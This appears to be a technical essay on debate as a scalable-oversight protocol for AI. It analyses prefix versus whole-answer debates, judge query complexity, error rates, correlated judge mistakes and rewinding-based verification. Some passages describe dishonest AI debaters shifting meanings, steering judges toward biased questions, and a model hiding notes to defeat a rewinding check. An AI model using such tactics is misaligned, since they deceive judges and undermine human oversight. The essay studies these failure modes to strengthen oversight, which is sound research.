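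Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) make this precise in what they call debate with a witness. The first debater writes down a complete proposed solution, which in the caffeine example is a plan for answering the question with a justification for each step. The debaters then go through a procedure to check the solution, and the opponent can stop at any step it believes is wrong. Under the theorem for judgements that don't vary, the number of human judgements stays constant however long the solution and the check are, as long as the check takes polynomial time. Both debaters receive the solution as an input, so the theorem's guarantee of an efficient debate doesn't cover the work of finding a solution.

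A software example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) shows how little the judge may have to read. One debater writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. The first debater traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a single call to a library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the documentation is for a different version. The judge then only has to look up which version is installed.

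Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, consider a task much like the 64 plans. An AI agent carries out a social science project with many decisions, each with several plausible choices. A series of prefix debates would settle these decisions one by one. Li and colleagues instead have the agent finish the paper and the code, and then defend the paper's claims. When the opponent disputes a claim, the agent splits it into supporting claims and the opponent picks one to pursue, until they reach a claim the judge can settle directly.

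In the paper's example, the agent might calculate hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then write about the most surprising one. A list of the decisions in the plan could easily omit how many subgroups to try before choosing, but a critic who sees the finished work can still object to how the statistic was chosen.

Whole-answer debate also holds Alice to one plan. In a series she may name a different plan in every debate, because each question is only about whether some plan fits. A reader of Barnes and colleagues' report described the same freedom in a word-guessing game. A player who never settles on a word can keep answering questions, switching to another word that fits the earlier answers whenever the guesser gets close. Switching plans does no harm with a perfect judge, but with a fallible one Alice could win support for one piece with one plan and for the next piece with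 another, and only the last debate would test the pieces together.

Recent experiments use whole answers too. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one model writes a solution to a problem, and a critic may agree or disagree with it. A weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the critic's position or argument.

### When the whole answer cannot come first

All of this assumes that a complete answer can exist before the first debate, which isn't true when later choices depend on what happens after the earlier ones.

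Suppose the caffeine researcher decides to use published trials and searches for them before choosing a measure of learning. The search may turn up thirty trials that report final exam marks, or none, and the right measure depends on the result. A complete answer is then a contingency plan, with a choice for every possible result. If the first two steps can each have ten results, the plan has to contain 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 choices, although the researcher will make only three of them. With twenty decisions and only two possible results after each, the plan has to contain 2²⁰ − 1 choices, which is more than a million.

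A debate about the first decision does not need the whole contingency plan. Write a₁, a₂, … for the researcher's actions and r₁, r₂, … for the results. The claim that a₁ is a good first action then has the form

∀r₁ ∃a₂ ∀r₂ ∃a₃ … the outcome is acceptable.

Bob names an awkward result, Alice says what the researcher should do next, Bob names another result, and so on. They follow one path through the contingency plan and leave the rest unstated. A verdict for Alice supports her first action but doesn't give the researcher a complete plan. Once the researcher has acted and seen the real result, the next decision needs a new debate.

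This formula assumes that the world always produces the worst possible result. Usually the researcher would settle for a good chance of success, in which case the debate has to be about probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) prove guarantees for such debates, provided that small errors in the probabilities of individual judgements cannot change the final result much.

Irving and colleagues' rule of one debate per action is meant for tasks like this. The debaters argue about an entire action at a time, not each bit of it, so the researcher's three decisions would take three debates rather than six. The witness objection doesn't defeat this kind of series because each debate is about a whole answer, though a small one.

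Answers that are too long to write down, such as a complete strategy for Go, also lead to a series of debates. Two debaters can play out a game to settle whether the first player can force a win, but that game shows only one branch of the winning strategy. Asking for the first player's moves one at a time, only in the positions that come up, takes at most 150 debates in a game limited to 300 turns. A 100-page report is different because the debaters can write all of it before they begin.

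The witness objection is also weaker when the claim is that nothing better exists. Suppose the researcher wants the cheapest acceptable plan and Alice proposes one that costs 6,000 dollars. Showing the plan proves that it exists, but not that there is nothing cheaper. In a whole-answer debate, Bob can win by naming a cheaper plan. If he doesn't, the judge has to conclude that there is none, and this conclusion is only as reliable as Bob's search.

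This difficulty also appears in the theory for debaters with limited computing power. The main results of Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) are for problems where the correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof that an algorithm with access to human judgement can check within a set time. If the answer to "Is there an acceptable plan for less than 6,000 dollars?" is "yes", the plan itself is such a proof. If the answer is "no", the shortest proof may be almost as long as a list of all the cheaper plans and what is wrong with each. That list is manageable for 64 plans, but its length doubles with each bit added to the description of a plan.

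It can help here to split the question into three debates, on whether any cheaper plan uses new data, whether any uses published trials, and whether any uses university records. Bob would have fewer plans to search in each debate, and Alice might have one argument that rules out a whole group, such as the ten weeks the ethics committee takes. These are prefix questions, but the prefix algorithm would use a single debate on whether a cheaper plan exists and stop if the answer was "no". Splitting requires a separate "no" for every group, so it is practical only when a few groups cover all the possibilities.

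### One question for any answer

In the comments on Barnes and colleagues' report, a reader relayed a suggestion from the AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant for getting a free-form answer out of a single yes/no debate. The suggestion is to ask whether to eat "whatever it is that you think I should eat for dinner tonight".

If "you" means Alice and she thinks the answer is potatoes, the question amounts to "Should I eat potatoes tonight?" Alice argues for yes and Bob for no. The judge still gives only one bit, and Alice supplies the suggestion of potatoes. The person asking learns what to have for dinner if the judge says yes, but otherwise learns only that Alice's suggestion was poor.

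One of the report's authors replied that they weren't sure it would work, because of how their rules define what a question means. If debaters disagree about a question's meaning, the rules settle the dispute by imagining what the questioner would have said they meant when they wrote it. At that point the questioner didn't know what Alice thought, so they couldn't say whether their question was equivalent to "Should I eat potatoes tonight?" They could confirm that it would be equivalent if Alice thought they should eat potatoes. The author expected this conditional version to work as long as it referred to only one debater's beliefs. The author was less sure whether the meaning of the question that starts the whole debate should be allowed to depend on things the questioner doesn't know when asking.

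This doubt matters in practice because Barnes and colleagues had found that dishonest debaters exploited vague terms by claiming to have meant whatever suited them at the time. Their remedy was cross-examination, which lets a debater question copies of its opponent that cannot communicate with each other and show the judge any inconsistency. A question whose meaning depends on Alice's private opinion lets her shift her meaning in the same way. The simplest fix is to have her state her choice before the debate starts. The question then no longer refers to her beliefs, and the debate becomes an ordinary whole-answer debate with a yes/no verdict. The same would work for "Should I follow the research plan that you think is best?", with no need to divide the plan into pieces.

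### Related protocols

The closest published method to the series of debates writes a text one bit at a time within a single debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) designed it for human judgements that vary from person to person, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) uses it as an example. The method starts from fixed instructions in plain language. For the caffeine question, these might be to search for studies, discard any with clear flaws, keep randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and then analyse the data.

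Alice carries out the instructions. For each bit of the record, she states the probability that it should be 1, given the earlier bits that matter to it. The two debaters then produce a random number together, so that neither controls it, and this number determines the bit. Bob can stop the process at any point. Suppose Alice leaves out a study after estimating a 75% chance that a person would call it clearly flawed, and Bob objects. Human raters then judge the study. Alice wins if the share who call it clearly flawed is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

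In this protocol, Bob objects that a step departs from the instructions. In a prefix debate, he would argue that a step cannot lead to an acceptable answer, which requires considering everything that might follow. Avoiding this greatly reduces the work people have to do, since they settle at most one dispute however long the record is. But somebody must already have instructions for producing the answer, and a person who asks for a research plan usually has none.

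Kovařík and Carey remark that any debate about an "n-dimensional question" reduces to n debates about one dimension each, which is close to this idea. They have in mind quantities with a true value, like the distance to the Moon. For example, three separate debates could establish the three coordinates of a position in space, in any order. The researcher's decisions, like the variables in the satisfiability example, depend on each other. One acceptable plan uses university records and another requires only six weeks of caffeine use, but no acceptable plan does both.

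*BELLE* (2025) has language models debate how to answer questions that require several linked facts. The models argue over which operations to use, and a judge decides whether the debate has established the right combination or should continue. The judge then issues a step-by-step plan as a whole, without ruling on whether any individual step leaves a good continuation open.

Another of the 2023 protocols could compress the series into one debate. In it, Alice writes out the entire record of a computation, Bob points to one supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that place. The computation could be the prefix algorithm itself. Alice would list all seven questions about the research plan, her verdict on each, and the resulting plan. If the plan is unacceptable, at least one of her verdicts must be wrong, because correct verdicts always lead to an acceptable plan. Bob picks out a wrong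 verdict, and the two of them debate only that question. But Alice has already shown everyone a complete plan, so Bob could just as well attack the plan directly.

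## How many debates, rounds and judgements it takes

The number of debates determines the total work, the number of rounds that must happen one after another determines how long the person waits for an answer, and what the judge reads or decides in each debate determines how demanding the judge's job is. The caffeine researcher who starts with the opening question needs seven debates in seven rounds. Hiring more judges wouldn't speed this up, because each question depends on the previous verdict.

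### The minimum number of debates

A verdict is a single bit, so k verdicts can come out in at most 2ᵏ ways. The procedure turns each sequence of verdicts into one answer, so it can produce at most 2ᵏ different answers. Now take N possible answers, any of which might turn out to be the only acceptable one. The procedure has to be able to produce all of them, so 2ᵏ must be at least N, and therefore

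k ≥ log₂ N.

This limit holds whatever the questions are about. Choosing among the 64 research plans takes at least six debates. If the procedure must also be able to report that no plan is acceptable, it has 65 possible outcomes and needs at least seven debates. In general, choosing one of 2ᵐ answers or reporting failure takes at least m + 1 debates, which is the number the prefix algorithm uses.

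Having many acceptable answers hardly reduces the number of debates needed in the worst case. Suppose 32 of the 64 plans are acceptable, but nobody knows which. Five debates can lead to at most 32 different plans, and all of those might be unacceptable. A procedure must be able to produce at least 33 plans to be sure of including an acceptable one, and that still takes six debates. A researcher who could check a complete plan would do better to pick plans at random until one passed, which would take about two checks on average.

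The limit applies only to answers that people work out from verdicts alone. A whole-answer debate escapes it, because Alice supplies the answer.

### A 500-word answer

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and 500 words of English come to about 650 tokens. One of the models used in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens. Finding one token by repeatedly halving that list takes about 16.6 yes/no questions, each settled by a debate, so 650 tokens take roughly 10,800 debates. At ten minutes each, that is about 1,800 hours of judging.

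Most of this effort would go on ruling out words that nobody would write next. Better questions take account of which answers are likely. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy is

H = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + …

The entropy H of a distribution is the average information, in bits, needed to identify an object drawn from it. *Twenty Questions Games Always End With Yes* (2010) restates the standard result that the best strategy for identifying the object takes at least H yes/no questions on average, and fewer than H + 1. *Twenty (simple) questions* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2016) proved that a questioner can stay within H + 1 by asking only "Does it come before this item in the list?" and "Is it this item?"

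English text is highly predictable. Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a passage and estimated that each character carries about one bit of information. Scheibner and colleagues found that a token of web text averages 4.79 characters, so the 650-token answer is about 3,100 characters long and takes about 3,000 debates. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, used a language model to measure the entropy of 925 short stories. Their result works out to 3.7 bits per token, or about 2,400 debates for a text of the same length.

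To get these savings, the procedure would work like file compression. A predictive model gives each possible text a code, with shorter codes for likelier texts, and the prefix algorithm settles the bits of the code instead of the bits of the text. The number of debates is then the length of the compressed answer in bits. The average holds only if the model predicts acceptable answers well. A correct answer that the model gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰ takes about 5,000 debates, so the savings are smallest when the right answer is unexpected. The questions would also be strange, because the codes group continuations by probability rather than meaning. One debate might be about whether an acceptable answer continues with any of "the", "seven" or "Norway".

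Longer answers should need slightly fewer debates per word. Scheibner and colleagues found that web text keeps getting more predictable as a model sees more of what came before, up to at least 10,000 characters. But even 3,000 debates would take 500 hours. To save human time, Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the judge's decisions and letting it judge most debates. The number of debates and rounds would stay the same.

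### Larger pieces

The number of debates depends on the number of alternatives, not the number of words needed to write them down. A plan with twenty design decisions, each with four options, takes 40 debates, even if it is fifty pages long.

Zhong and colleagues' work suggests how a text might divide into meaningful pieces. They had language models split each story into a few coherent chunks, then split those chunks again, down to single tokens. Their statistical model fitted fiction best when each split produced up to four chunks. A report built on this pattern could have a main idea, four sections and four points in each section, or 21 pieces in all. Choosing each piece from eight candidates takes three debates, so the whole report takes 3 × 21 = 63 debates.

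Organising the text as a tree doesn't reduce the number of choices by itself. In Zhong and colleagues' model, the possible ways of dividing up a text account for about as much information per token as was measured in the stories using a language model. Settling the whole tree down to the last word would therefore take about as many debates as settling the words from left to right. Stopping at the main points and letting a debater write the rest reduces the number of debates.

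Stopping early means that no prefix debate covers the wording. Somebody also has to supply the eight candidates for each piece, and if all eight are bad, the procedure cannot find a good one.

### Why the questions must wait for each other

In the satisfiability example, correct verdicts on separate variables combined into a wrong answer. The same thing can happen if the acceptable answers are 01 and 10, because asking about each bit separately can yield 00.

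A cleverer way of combining the verdicts wouldn't help. The four questions of this kind ask whether the first or second bit can be 0 or 1. The correct verdicts are all yes when the acceptable answers are 01 and 10, and also when they are 00 and 11. These two cases have no acceptable answer in common, so any rule that uses only these verdicts must fail in at least one of them.

Questions about whole groups of answers can run in parallel, but it takes many more of them. Gerbner and Vizer (2016), in *Rounds in a combinatorial search problem*, studied questions of the form "Is there an acceptable item in this set?" With n items and r rounds, they proved that the worst case takes at most r × n^(1/r) questions and at least r × n^(1/r) − 2r + 1. The method is to divide the items into equal groups, ask about all the groups but one at the same time, and repeat the process inside a group that contains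 an acceptable item. For the 64 research plans, this gives:

| Rounds | Debates in each round | Most debates in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 7, then up to 8 | 15 |
| 3 | 3, 3, then up to 4 | 10 |
| 6 | 1 in each of the first five, then up to 2 | 7 |

The researcher could settle one of the three decisions in each of three rounds. This takes at most ten debates instead of seven, but less than half as many rounds.

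Settling a 3,000-bit answer one bit at a time takes about 3,000 rounds, or three weeks of nonstop debate at ten minutes a round. Settling four bits at a time reduces this to 750 rounds, but each round needs 15 simultaneous debates, about 11,250 in total. Gerbner and Vizer's lower bound implies that any method using questions of this type needs at least 10,501 debates to finish in 750 rounds.

If there is only one correct answer, such as the output of a fixed calculation, all the debates can run at once. Each debate is about a different bit of that answer, so correct verdicts always fit together, and m debates in a single round are enough. This requires the questions to be about separate bits. *Searching, Sorting, and Cake Cutting in Rounds* (2020) shows that finding an item in a sorted list by comparisons has a trade-off like the one in the table, and notes that each round with a human annotator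 has a cost.

When several answers qualify, a random rule can sometimes single one out first. *Derandomizing Isolation In Catalytic Logspace* (2025) describes a classic case, in which the task is to pair up all the members of a network. Random weights leave a single pairing with the lowest total weight, and questions asked in parallel then reveal it.

### How much the judge reads

A judge can settle a very large question by reading very little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) measure how much the judge must read with Debate Query Complexity. For a function f that turns n input bits into one output bit, this is the smallest number of bits the judge needs to read, from the input and the debate together, for the honest debater to always be able to force the right verdict. The debate can be any length, because only the bits the judge reads count.

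Their main tool is the 2023 method in which Alice writes out a whole computation and Bob points to one mistake. They call it cross-examination, a name Barnes and colleagues gave to a different technique. Suppose the computation is a circuit of s gates, each combining two bits into one by a simple rule such as "and" or "or".

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob either accepts her record or points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs.
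3. The judge reads which gate Bob chose, and then reads the output and the two inputs that Alice gave for it.

If Alice's final output is wrong, some gate must be the first to have a wrong value. Its inputs are right, so Bob can point to it and win. If her whole record is right, he has nothing to point to. Naming one of s gates takes log₂ s bits, and the judge reads three more, so the Debate Query Complexity of f is at most

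log₂ s + 3.

The same method works when the computation is the judge's own reasoning. Irving and colleagues proved that every problem in PSPACE has a debate that a polynomial-time judge can decide. Alice can write out that judge's entire calculation at the end of the debate, and a new judge only has to check the step that Bob disputes. The calculation has polynomially many gates, so the logarithm of the number of gates is at most a constant times log n.

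Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove the converse. A judge who reads only O(log n) bits can follow only polynomially many paths through a debate, so a table of polynomial size describes the judge completely. The functions with a Debate Query Complexity of O(log n) are therefore exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by giving the algorithm polynomial-length advice that depends only on the length of the input.

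The judge cannot do much better than this. Each bit the judge reads can lead to one of two places to look next, so a judge who reads k bits can reach fewer than 2ᵏ places across all possible debates. If f depends on every bit of its input, the judge must be able to reach all n of them, which takes at least log₂ n bits. For a million-bit input the minimum is 20, which is around the number of queries Brown-Cohen and colleagues say is needed however complex the problem is. But their method takes 43 if the judge's calculation has n² gates.

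### One billion gates

Suppose a circuit of a billion gates produces a 3,000-bit answer y. About 30 bits are enough to name any gate, so the judge needs 33 bits for cross-examination.

In a whole-answer debate, Alice claims that y is the circuit's output. A few thousand extra gates can compare the output with y and reduce the result to a single bit, and the judge still reads 33 bits. With one debate for each bit of y, the judge reads 33 bits in each of 3,000 debates, or 99,000 bits in total. With 10,800 debates, the total is about 356,000 bits.

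Repeating the debate doesn't help here, because Alice would write the same billion values each time, and if Bob can't find a mistake in them, every bit of y is right. The same comparison holds for a search problem if the billion gates check whether a proposed answer is acceptable. Alice names an answer, and the judge needs 33 bits whether the question is about that answer or about a prefix.

Like the PSPACE theorem, these figures assume unlimited debaters and a faultless judge. They also assume that everyone knows the circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems what happens with limited debaters, with judges whose workings are hidden, and with questions that call for human judgement, and whether real language models would show the same pattern. Bits are a poor measure of human effort. "Gate 512,338,901" is a short message, but a person may need a lot of background to understand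 what that gate is supposed to do.

The comparison is similar for human judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) need a constant number of them for a complete answer, and a series of yes/no debates needs that number for each debate.

### When one debate has to run many times

The counts so far assume that Bob can find Alice's mistake. Li and colleagues also work out the counts when he has to guess where it is. In their example, a claim is true if most of the published papers on a topic support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half the papers support it, so at least a sixth of all the papers don't support it although she says they do. If Bob picks a paper at random from those she counts as supporting the claim, he therefore has at least a 1/4 chance (1/6 ÷ 2/3) of finding one that doesn't.

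If each paper's support depends on other claims, Bob has to guess again at every level. If his chance of guessing correctly at each level is 1/ρ and there are d levels, his chance of reaching a false claim that the judge can check is at least 1/ρᵈ, so he may need about ρᵈ runs. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1,024 runs for one verdict, and about three million for a 3,000-bit answer.

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can access human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. An earlier protocol can reduce the number of human judgements to one, but only if the debaters work through the whole tree of claims. If that tree splits 99 ways, one for each paper, at each of five levels, it has about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom.

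ρ measures how sensitive the argument is, and it is high when a single mistake can overturn the conclusion. A "no" to a prefix question can be this sensitive. For example, the claim that none of 32 plans is acceptable is wrong if even one plan is acceptable. If only one is, and Bob has to check plans at random, each check has a 1 in 32 chance of finding it.

### Checking without an opponent

An October 2026 protocol checks a complete answer without a second debater. It starts from the objection in *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) that debate only works if one of the two models is truthful. Without a truthful opponent, no efficient method can check every computation that relies on human judgements, because the result might depend on every judgement being right. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the computation is robust, meaning its output stays the same if up to some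 fraction ε of the judgements are wrong.

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, make the checking cheaper by using the fact that people can save an AI model's state and restore it later:

1. The model carries out the computation and fixes an encoded record of it, including every human judgement it claims to have used.
2. The checker asks for a few symbols of the record, and restores the model to its saved state before each question. The model cannot remember the other questions, so it cannot adjust its replies to them.
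3. The encoding spreads any inconsistency across many symbols, so these few are enough to show whether the record is consistent.
4. The checker picks some of the recorded judgements at random and asks people the same questions.

If the output is wrong and the record is consistent, more than a fraction ε of the recorded judgements must be false. A random sample of about 1.8/ε judgements misses all the false ones at most one time in six. The whole check accepts a wrong output at most one time in three, and repeating it reduces that risk. The number of rounds grows logarithmically with the computation's size.

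In a test modelled on the MNIST debate experiment, Guan and colleagues checked majority votes among as many as 67 million predictions by an image classifier, which stood in for the human judge. The checker consulted the classifier about 76 times, regardless of the number of votes, and had less than a one in a trillion chance of accepting a wrong result. The test was a favourable case because they selected images with clear majorities. They point out that anyone could estimate a simple majority by sampling votes, without a model's help.

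The protocol covers all m bits of an output at once, which strengthens the case for checking whole answers. But it needs a fixed procedure for producing the answer, as does the 2023 protocol that writes a text bit by bit. The guarantee also fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the checker doesn't restore.

Under the robustness assumption, the protocol can need as many human judgements as checking each bit separately. One of Guan and colleagues' examples is a model that reads a company's records and outputs one bit for each law, indicating whether the company has broken it. Suppose there are 200 laws, each with its own equal share of the judgements, and that a bit can change once 30% of its judgements are wrong. Checking one law alone would take a sample of six judgements. But 30% of one law's share is only 0.15% of all the judgements, so ε for the complete output is about 0.0015,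 and the sample has to contain about 1,200 judgements, which is 200 times six. The protocol saves human effort only when the parts of an answer depend on the same judgements, as when a few findings about the company's accounts are relevant to many of the laws.

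## How errors accumulate from piece to piece

The judge can make a mistake on any verdict in the series, and the effect on the final answer depends mainly on how those mistakes are related. Random mistakes are fairly easy to correct, but mistakes that recur whenever the same question comes up are much harder to deal with, and debaters have an incentive to find them.

### Independent errors

Suppose each verdict is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The chance that all m verdicts in a series are right is then (1 − e)ᵐ. The table gives this chance for the six debates used to choose a research plan, the 63 used to settle the main points of a report, a series of 1,000, and the 3,000 used to spell out a 500-word answer.

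| Error rate per verdict | 6 verdicts | 63 verdicts | 1,000 verdicts | 3,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 0.1% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 1% | 94% | 53% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 99.4% | 94% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.001% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

A judge who is right 99% of the time would almost never get through 1,000 verdicts without a mistake. To have a 99% chance of getting all 1,000 right, the judge would need an error rate of about 1 in 100,000.

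The union bound gives the same figure with less work. The chance of at least one wrong verdict is at most m × e, which is 1% for 1,000 verdicts with an error rate of 1 in 100,000. This bound holds even if the errors are correlated, and correlation can make a series more likely to be free of mistakes. If a judge is very unreliable on 1% of requests and always right on the rest, the overall error rate may be 1%, but 99% of series contain no mistakes. Correlation is harmful when it links repeated debates on the same question, because repetition is the main way to reduce error.

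### Repeating each debate

The simplest form of repetition is to hold several debates on each question and take the majority verdict. If each verdict has a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority of five is wrong 0.9% of the time, and the majority of 19 is wrong about once in 250,000 questions. A 1,000-piece answer needs an error rate of at most 1 in 100,000 per question. Seventeen debates fall just short of that, so each question takes 19, and the whole answer takes 19 × 1,000 = 19,000 debates.

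It is cheaper to stop as soon as one verdict has a clear lead. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, use a rule that continues until one option is k votes ahead. If each vote is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong option, the rule picks the right option with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.9, a lead of six is enough for 1,000 pieces. Reaching it takes about 7.5 votes on average, so the total falls to about 7,500 debates. The lead needed grows only logarithmically with the number of pieces.

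Meyerson and colleagues tested the rule on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks must move from one peg to another, one disk at a time, with no disk on top of a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a fresh copy of a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, and required a lead of three votes. They also discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, because confusion in one part of a reply often came with errors elsewhere. The system made every move correctly, though one move took 18 rounds of voting.

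The method requires the right answer to be at least as likely as any wrong one at every step. This was a reasonable assumption for the puzzle, since every prompt included a strategy and the model only had to carry it out. But a prefix question is about whether any acceptable answer begins with that prefix, and nobody can give the judge a rule for deciding that.

The same arithmetic favours whole-answer debate. It depends on only one verdict, so five debates are enough to reduce a 10% error rate to below 1%. A series of yes/no debates needs about 1,500 times as many debates to produce a 1,000-piece answer with the same reliability. This comparison assumes the judge is as reliable on a complete answer as on a prefix question.

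### Wrong verdicts that do no harm

The formula (1 − e)ᵐ often underestimates the chance of an acceptable answer, because a wrong verdict doesn't always spoil the answer. A false "yes" does spoil it, because no acceptable answer contains the chosen piece at that point. A false "no" abandons a branch that would have worked, which does no harm if the other branch also works.

Both cases occur in the choice among 64 research plans. A false "yes" to new data leaves only the 32 plans that use new data, none of which is acceptable. A false "no" to published trials leads to university records, where an acceptable plan remains. A false "no" to final exam marks leaves the researcher with the grade average, which also works with published trials. But a false "no" on the last question leads to an unacceptable plan, because it replaces six weeks of caffeine use with a year, and no acceptable plan combines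 a year of use with published trials.

Four of the six verdicts on the correct path must be right, and the other two can be wrong without harm as long as the later verdicts are right. With a 10% error rate, the researcher gets an acceptable plan 65% of the time, compared with 53% if every mistake were fatal. A false "no" is safer when there are more acceptable answers and they are more widely spread, and it then makes sense for the judge to demand stronger evidence for "yes" than for "no". If only one answer is acceptable, every mistake is fatal and the original formula is exact.

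### Backtracking

After a "no" to the first alternative, the prefix algorithm takes the second without asking about it. Asking anyway can reveal a mistake. If both alternatives get a "no", then either one of these verdicts is wrong or the procedure was already in a dead end. It can respond by removing the last piece and trying again:

1. Ask whether an acceptable answer continues with the first alternative. If the verdict is yes, add that piece.
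2. If the verdict is no, ask about the second alternative. If the verdict is yes, add that piece.
3. If both verdicts are no, remove the most recent piece.

This is a form of noisy binary search, a search by halving that tolerates wrong replies. Suppose again that each verdict has a 10% chance of being wrong. Each move depends on at most two verdicts, so at least 80% of moves go the right way. The right way is forwards if an acceptable continuation exists and backwards if it doesn't. Each wrong move takes one right move to undo, so the procedure gains at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 pieces per move on average.

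Once the answer is complete, the procedure keeps asking whether it is acceptable. Each "yes" counts as another step forwards and each "no" cancels one, so an unacceptable answer soon starts to lose pieces. If an acceptable 1,000-piece answer exists, the procedure has a more than 99.99% chance of holding one after 2,000 moves. That takes at most 4,000 debates, compared with 7,500 for voting until one side leads by six. The number of debates also grows only in proportion to m, because the procedure doesn't need to be nearly certain about each piece before moving to the next.

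### Checking the finished answer

A single debate about the whole answer at the end is a simpler safeguard. It can show that an answer is unacceptable but not which verdict was wrong, so the researcher has to run the whole series again. If a series succeeds 65% of the time, getting an acceptable answer takes about one and a half runs on average. If it succeeds 0.004% of the time, it takes about 23,000.

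These figures assume that the final check is never wrong. Suppose instead that it accepts 1% of unacceptable answers and rejects 1% of acceptable ones. For a series that succeeds 0.004% of the time, about 99.6% of the answers that pass the check are unacceptable, because unacceptable answers are so common that even the 1% accepted by mistake far outnumber the acceptable ones. A final check is therefore useful only if the series has a reasonable chance of success.

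In their safety case sketch, Buhl and colleagues propose a stricter check for research papers written by an AI system, which is to hold n debates about the finished paper and use it only if it passes all of them. With three independent debates, each with a 10% error rate, a bad paper gets through 1 time in 1,000, but 27% of good papers are also rejected.

### Judges who make the same mistakes

Voting, backtracking and repeated checks all depend on the judge having a fresh chance to be right each time the same question is debated. The UK AI Security Institute warns in its research agenda on complexity theory that human biases are "highly correlated across time and across different judges", so asking the same judge again, or a different one, may only reproduce the mistake.

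Repeated runs of one language model can be almost identical. In an experiment in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models cast votes on behalf of individual people. Anthropic's model Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of the people, and using five runs instead of one did not measurably change the error for the worst-represented group. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether research reports and coding work met specific requirements. Repeated votes by the same model helped, but nearly all of the gain came from the first three to five votes. The mistakes that remained were ones the model made consistently.

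Using different judges helps less than one might hope. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, a standard formula puts the information in their votes at

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. As k grows, this approaches 1/φ and never exceeds it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and the limit for any number of similar judges was about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of these "errors" may concern sentences that people themselves read differently. Kohli estimated that shared difficulty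 explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

More capable judges don't necessarily make more independent mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes their three votes worth about 1.4 independent ones. Adding weaker models to the panel roughly doubled the independent information, but a majority vote of the three strong models alone was still slightly more accurate.

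Peng and colleagues' results look more encouraging, with three leading models sharing only 16% of their errors on research reports and 21% on coding. But if two judges each get about 8% of items wrong and their errors are independent, both would be wrong on only about 4% of the items that at least one gets wrong. On that measure, a 16% overlap is about four times what chance would produce.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses a formula that shows where voting stops helping. Each question has its own probability of a correct verdict, and a higher correlation makes these probabilities vary more between questions. Where the probability is below one half, extra votes make the majority more likely to be wrong. With an average accuracy of 90% and a correlation of 0.2, the formula puts about 2.3% of questions in this group, so no amount of voting can reduce the error rate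 below that level, or about 23 wrong verdicts in 1,000.

Backtracking has the same weakness. If the judge consistently says "yes" to a bad plan, the procedure will accept that plan every time it checks. Letting the judges confer is no obvious solution either. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, suggests that discussing a yes/no verdict can spread a confident mistake from one judge to one that had been right.

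### How debaters can exploit a bias

Debaters choose what the judge sees, so even rare mistakes can have a large effect. Suppose the judge would wrongly accept 5% of bad plans, because each of those plans has a persuasive argument that the opponent cannot overcome. A false "yes" is unlikely on a question about one fixed bad plan. But if the question is whether any of 32 bad plans is acceptable, the debater arguing for yes can look for one the judge would accept. There is an 81% chance that at least one exists, if the judge's mistakes are independent from plan to plan.

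Whole-answer debate has a similar problem, because Alice can choose which of the 64 plans to propose. In either format, a judge's accuracy on randomly chosen plans may be a poor guide to their accuracy on the plans that skilled debaters select. The next debate in a series might catch the mistake, but only if it exposes a weakness in the same plan or forces Alice to switch to one the judge can assess correctly.

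Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over the many debates in training, but they are concerned about systematic errors, such as those caused by arguments that exploit emotions or cognitive biases. They suggest letting debaters block kinds of claims that people are likely to get wrong. The UK AI Security Institute lists as an open problem for prover-estimator debate whether Bob can prevent Alice from steering the argument to a question on which people are biased.

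### Obfuscated arguments

A debate can also fail even when the judge makes no mistakes. The honest debater may be sure that an argument is false but unable to find the flaw, and the judge cannot tell where to look. An argument whose flaw neither debater can find with reasonable effort is called an obfuscated argument.

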